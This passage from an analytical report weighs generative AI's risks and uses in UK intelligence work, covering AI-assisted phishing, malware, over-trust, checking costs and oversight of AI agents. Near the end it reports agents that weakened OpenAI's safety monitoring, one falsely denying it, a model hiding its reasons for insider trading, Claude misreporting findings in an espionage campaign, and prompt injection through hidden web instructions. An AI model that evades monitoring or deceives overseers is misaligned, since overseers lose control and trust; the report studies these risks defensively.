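The argument assumes that an attacker can fail and try again without consequences. This is largely true of phishing, in which a criminal sends a message to trick someone into giving up information or access. Janjeva and colleagues also asked llm_osint, the agent they tried on open-source research, for a targeted phishing message, and it wrote one. Fraudsters used to choose between sending a few careful messages and many crude ones, and a tool that researches each victim weakens that trade-off.

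Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by sending emails to 101 volunteers in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Of those who received a message that AI had researched and written, 54 per cent clicked the link. The click rate was the same for messages by human experts and 12 per cent for generic ones. The AI's research was accurate and useful for 88 per cent of the volunteers. The sample was small, and clicking a link does not mean that a fraud would have succeeded.

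Results differed for more complicated crimes. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) compared models with ordinary web search on romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Current models gave minimal practical help. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, gave substantially more once somebody had removed their safeguards. A company can ban users from its own service but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. This matters more as open-weight models improve, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed.

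An attacker who depends on secrecy has more to lose from failure. The Russian operators in OpenAI's October case used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and Linvill thinks this shortcut helped get them caught. An attacker also needs accuracy when the task is technical. Janjeva and colleagues acknowledge that an unskilled person who asks a chatbot about weapons may be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

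For defenders, the harm from an error depends largely on where it occurs. If a model wrongly picks out a post for an analyst to read, the agency loses a minute, but a false sentence in a finished assessment can mislead a minister. This is a strong argument against unchecked AI in final reports, and a weaker one against using it for the initial sorting of material.

### Malicious code, from 2024 to 2026

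In June 2024 Mercer and Watson concluded that generative AI could not by itself create new malware (malicious software) that exploited unknown flaws and got past the best defences. New malware had not noticeably increased since GPT-4's release in March 2023. The models could not find and exploit flaws on their own, or balance stealth against function as a skilled malware author does. The most advanced attack code was also missing from the models' training data, because it is too valuable for its owners to publish.

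In one experiment that seemed to contradict this, agents using GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of a set of known flaws after reading public descriptions of them. Mercer and Watson pointed out that the agents could search the web and that working attack code for 11 of the flaws was already online, so the agents may have found it there. They expected reconnaissance and phishing to be the nearer danger. Their figures supported this, since 75 per cent of the intrusions detected in the previous year had involved no malware. A UK Government forecast to 2025 had similarly rated an increase in scams and fraud as highly likely and new AI-made malware from criminals as less likely.

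A month later, in *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, Janjeva and colleagues looked for inflection points where generative AI might sharply increase the risk from malicious code, radicalisation or attack planning. They argued that evaluators should study attackers' readiness to adopt a tool as well as the tool's abilities. CREST's summary of the work, *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*, gives examples of such points, including AI systems that write sophisticated malware on their own or cooperate in malicious teams.

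The limits that Mercer and Watson described did not last long. In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. A year later Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. More recently, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as an early case of powerful capabilities combining with loss of control.

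Anthropic also reports that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

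## The recommendations to UK intelligence agencies and whether they are enough

Enthusiasts and sceptics largely agree that generative AI makes mistakes, but disagree about whether human checking and careful design can make it safe to use. Janjeva and colleagues think these measures can make it safe for most intelligence work, so much of their advice depends on analysts noticing the errors.

### Over-trust

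Over-trust is a user's readiness to accept a system's output without the checking it needs. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) attribute it partly to well-formed sentences, which create an "illusion of authority and credibility". People also already tend to trust systems that save them mental effort, which psychologists call automation bias.

Janjeva and colleagues present the link between fluency and trust as a finding by Talboy and Fuller, but it is closer to an argument. Talboy and Fuller gave chatbots classic puzzles from psychology, such as whether a large or a small hospital would have more days with an unusually high share of boys among its births. ChatGPT and Bard wrongly chose the large one and gave a plausible reason. This shows how convincing a wrong answer can look, but Talboy and Fuller didn't test users, so they didn't measure how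 many people would believe it.

Better models may make the problem worse. Martin and Mercer suggest that users are more likely to over-trust a model that is usually right than one that is obviously unreliable, and so could miss a serious falsehood. If so, checking has become harder to do well as error rates have fallen since 2023, even though it is needed less often.

Over-trust also affects institutions. Janjeva and colleagues cite the Post Office scandal, in which more than 700 British postmasters faced prosecution over 14 years, mainly on evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. Horizon involved neither AI nor fluent language, but its record of missing money was still believed over the word of the accused postmasters.

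### The "extremely junior analyst"

In July 2023, GCHQ's chief data scientist and Richard Carter, a computer scientist who advises CETaS, suggested treating an LLM as an "extremely junior analyst". Such an analyst's work is useful, but someone more experienced must validate it before it is circulated widely. In the version of their advice published by techUK, the comparison applies to early drafts of intelligence reports, which would need supervision and substantial revision.

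The rule is easy to remember and puts responsibility on a named person. It also fits the way agencies already work, since senior staff review junior staff's drafts. But a human junior writes a few pages a day, often shows uncertainty, and can explain where a claim came from. A model can produce hundreds of pages in the same confident tone, and its explanation of an answer may also be plausible but made up.

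Supervision also works best when the supervisor knows more than the junior. The techUK article warns that a user who knows less than the tool may believe convincing falsehoods. An analyst who has followed one army for ten years will spot a wrong unit name in a summary about it, but may miss the same kind of error about a country they have never studied, where a quick summary would be most tempting.

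A longer-term problem is deskilling, which Dover worries about as the analyst's job shifts towards finding the machine's errors. Analysts learn to recognise a bad source partly by reading many sources. If an agency gives most of that reading to software, it may eventually run short of the experienced people the rule requires.

Some critics thought the comparison undersold the technology. Wavell Room's *AI Spy*, a short reply on a British defence website, argued that AI would do much more for intelligence than draft low-level reports. Epoch AI's data-centre results suggest the reply was right about what AI can do, but the models failed in other parts of the same tests, so somebody still has to review their work.

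### What the 2023 report recommended

Janjeva and colleagues direct most of their advice on intelligence to the UK national security community as a whole. The table lists each measure with the main risk it addresses. In their report, access controls and logged prompts are suggested good practice, not formal recommendations.

| Measure | Risk |
|---|---|
| Explicit warnings in the interface about accuracy and reliability | Analysts accept fluent answers without checking them |
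| Study of how LLMs affect warrantry, and research on machine unlearning | An agency cannot remove data that the law requires it to delete |
| A human in the loop for agents, and limits on what agents can do | An agent takes a harmful step that nobody approved |
| Records of agents' actions and decisions | Nobody can explain a failure afterwards |
| A written account of the worst an agent could do | Staff give an agent more access than they realise |
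| Caveats at every stage, from commissioning to deployment | Buyers and managers lose sight of the tool's limits |
| Training, with practice in an isolated test environment | Users write poor prompts and miss hallucinations |
| Strict access controls on sensitive data | Staff misuse the data |
| Logs of prompts and outputs | Investigators cannot reproduce an error |

Most of these measures are cheap, and an agency could adopt them without waiting for better models. But they don't set an acceptable error rate or a test that a tool must pass before analysts rely on it.

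### Whether warnings change behaviour

The best test of on-screen warnings among the available experiments comes from Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them four problems: two logic questions from the American law school entrance test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. Correct answers earned a bonus. Some participants saw plain advice, and others saw one of three safeguards:

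- a standing disclaimer that urged them to verify the answer
- highlighting on the words about which the model was least certain
- advice that implied the answer without stating it.

The safeguards reduced over-reliance, but they generally also made people use good advice less. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers and 90 are right. If a warning makes an analyst reject a fifth of them at random, the analyst throws out two wrong answers and 18 right ones. The analyst now relies on fewer wrong answers but is no better at telling them from right ones. Bo and colleagues call that skill appropriate reliance. Only the disclaimer improved it, and it did so on the logic questions but not on the jars. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly trusting or rejecting the advice.

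This modestly supports the recommended warnings. The trade-off may be acceptable in a finished assessment, because an analyst can rewrite a true sentence that the warning led them to reject. It is worse when analysts first sort the material, because those who distrust the tool go back to leaving most of the posts unread.

An AI disclaimer may also increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory survey of 52 people, Todkar (2026) found that some took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which increased their trust. The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much influence people said it had. But participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the most effective version, so the question was probably a poor measure of influence. The survey is a reason to test the wording of warnings, but it doesn't support much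 beyond that.

Sources may work better than warnings. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and Liao describe an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sences or when its explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that agencies should link each statement to the passage that supports it. The techUK article had already called for verifiable sources. A link helps only if the analyst opens it and the passage supports the statement.

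None of these experiments used intelligence analysts, and none resembled a full shift of reviewing. Four problems are too few to show whether a reviewer would still be alert at the two-hundredth summary of the day. If 99 per cent of statements are correct, a reviewer who reads 200 of them will see about two errors, and long runs of correct statements give little reason to keep looking. An agency could measure its reviewers' alertness by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many they catch. That count would be a better guide than the tool's accuracy or the reviewers' confidence.

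### The cost of checking

The main argument for these tools is that they save time, but checking their output takes time. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) warn that corroborating AI output manually could be slow enough to erode any gain in timeliness. This is their judgement, and they did not measure how long checking takes. They also cite an estimate from a 2019 US study that AI could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year by helping with tasks such as transcription and research. That study predates the current generation of chatbots.

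Whether a tool saves time depends on how long each check takes. Suppose a request for information takes an analyst eight hours, and a tool drafts an answer in ten minutes with 60 factual statements. If the analyst spends five minutes tracing each statement, the whole job takes five hours and ten minutes, a saving of about a third. At eight minutes each, it takes slightly longer than doing the work by hand. These figures are invented, but they show why good citations matter. If citations cut each check from eight minutes to two, the whole job would take about two hours.

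An agency can also check only the important claims. A wrong date in a background paragraph may not matter, but a claim that troops have left their barracks needs a second source. Someone still has to decide which claims are important, and checking them won't reveal a vital fact that the tool left out. The savings are therefore most reliable in low-stakes work, such as sorting posts or translating material for a first look.

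### Warrants and machine unlearning

Human checking does not address the legal problem. UK agencies collect some digital intelligence under warrants, and they must delete it from their systems when the warrants expire. Staff can find and delete a record in a database, but an LLM has no such record because training mixes the influence of each document with that of everything else.

Janjeva and colleagues suggest research into machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. Retraining a large model without those examples is expensive, and impractical to repeat every time a warrant lapses. But unlearning is hard to verify, because a model that no longer gives a name in answer to one question may still give it in answer to another.

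The problem arises when an agency trains a model further on its own operational data, or when it buys one that already contains large amounts of personal information from the web. An industry interviewee told Janjeva and colleagues that buying such a model "could be a disaster from a compliance point of view". The agency would not have chosen the personal information in the model and could not list it.

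An agency can avoid much of the first problem by keeping material collected under warrant out of training. The software can instead store documents in an ordinary database and put the relevant ones into the prompt when an analyst asks a question. When the warrant expires, staff can delete the documents without changing the model's parameters. But summaries and logs may still contain the information. The advice to record every prompt and output creates more copies to purge, and Janjeva and colleagues do not say how long an agency should keep them.

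### The April 2024 report

A CETaS report addresses some of these questions. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the UK's top-level intelligence assessments, commissioned it. Richard Carter co-wrote it with Hughes and others, but Mercer was not an author. The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to fictitious AI findings about a threat to an election.

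The officials examined the AI findings much more closely than they normally examine intelligence, and wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause. One official who admitted knowing little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

Over-trust may therefore be mainly a problem for busy analysts, while decision-makers may trust the tools too little. The exercise is limited evidence for this, because the officials knew researchers were watching and the imaginary system sorted data into categories rather than writing fluent prose. A minister would also have no reason to be wary of a polished assessment that did not mention the use of AI.

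Hughes and colleagues are also firmer about the cost of not using AI. UK standards require an assessment to be comprehensive, and they argue that an agency which ignores a useful tool risks breaching that standard. Their recommendations focus on what happens between the tool and the decision:

- standard terms for describing uncertainty that comes from AI
- plain-language assessments, with technical detail on request
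- a review of analysts' training needs
- training for decision-makers and their staff
- optional expert briefings before high-stakes meetings
- formal accreditation of AI systems used in analysis and assessment.

Accreditation fills the largest gap in the 2023 recommendations, because it requires someone to test a system before analysts rely on it. In April 2024 the agencies had detailed policies on AI, but the UK Government had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for AI systems. Hughes and colleagues propose that central experts set the requirements and each organisation approve systems for particular tasks. A tool might then be approved for sorting Russian news reports but not for summarising intercepted messages.

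The scheme would need to test models repeatedly, which would require money and skilled staff. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91 per cent of machine-learning models got worse over time, as new data came to differ from their training data. Commercial suppliers also replace their models every few months, so an approval could soon refer to a system no longer in use.

### UK policy since 2023

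The Government began with general guidance. In June 2023 the Cabinet Office told civil servants to verify the output of generative AI and to take care with personal data. The *Generative AI Framework for HMG* followed in January 2024, and the broader *AI Playbook for the UK Government* in February 2025. One of the Playbook's principles is meaningful human control. All three apply across government, so they do not specify how much checking an intelligence assessment needs.

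Ministers responded cautiously to the April 2024 report. In the official announcement, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said the Government would "carefully consider" the findings. This did not commit the Government to any of the six recommendations, and the Conservatives lost office less than three months later. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in the same announcement that the agency needed to keep exploiting AI to identify threats. In a foreword to the report, she and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote that questions of bias and source validation apply to AI as much as to traditional sources.

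The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, which became law in the same week, created a lighter system of authorisation for some bulk personal datasets, which are collections of information mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. It covers datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, and one relevant factor is whether they made the information public themselves. This should make it easier for agencies to hold some of the open-source material that AI tools need, though it does not make that material easier to remove from a trained model.

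### Agents as an insider risk

AI agents need controls on what they do as well as checks on what they write. Janjeva and colleagues refer agencies to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance for software developers. OWASP lists "excessive agency" among the top ten risks of LLM applications, and says it arises when systems have too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy.

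A sensible worst case for an agent that gathers open-source intelligence might be that it logs in to a forum and sends a message, alerting the target to the agency's interest. The simplest protection is to let the agent read pages but not post, email or create accounts. A human in the loop could then approve any exception. Janjeva and colleagues require such a person but do not specify which actions need approval. The agent would save no time if an officer had to approve every page it opens, but an officer who reviewed only the final dossier would be too late to stop the message.

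In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer treat the problem as one of personnel security. They define an insider as someone who betrays trust by misusing legitimate access, and extend the definition to AI. The junior-analyst rule is mainly about competence, but an agency also vets its junior analysts, limits what they can open and watches for signs of trouble. Martin and Mercer propose similar steps for AI:

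- Before giving a system access, an organisation would examine its origin, its training data and its results on tests of honesty and ability. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model, would serve as a kind of CV.
- After giving it access, the organisation would monitor it for unusual behaviour and stop it from gradually accumulating permissions.
- Models from different suppliers could check one another's outputs, much as colleagues may notice when someone behaves oddly.

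Martin and Mercer also advise "extreme caution" before deploying fully autonomous systems. Their approach covers the danger, missed by warnings about accuracy, that an outsider could manipulate a competent system through instructions hidden on a web page. But the evidence behind it is weak, and they acknowledge that many personnel security practices have little empirical support even for humans. Some of their examples of AI insiders come from experiments, including one in which a model traded on inside information and hid its reasons. They note that such behaviour need not involve an intention to deceive.

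The case for monitoring AI agents has since become stronger. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. An agency that follows the 2023 advice to record its AI agents' actions should therefore keep the records and the recording software where the agents cannot change them.
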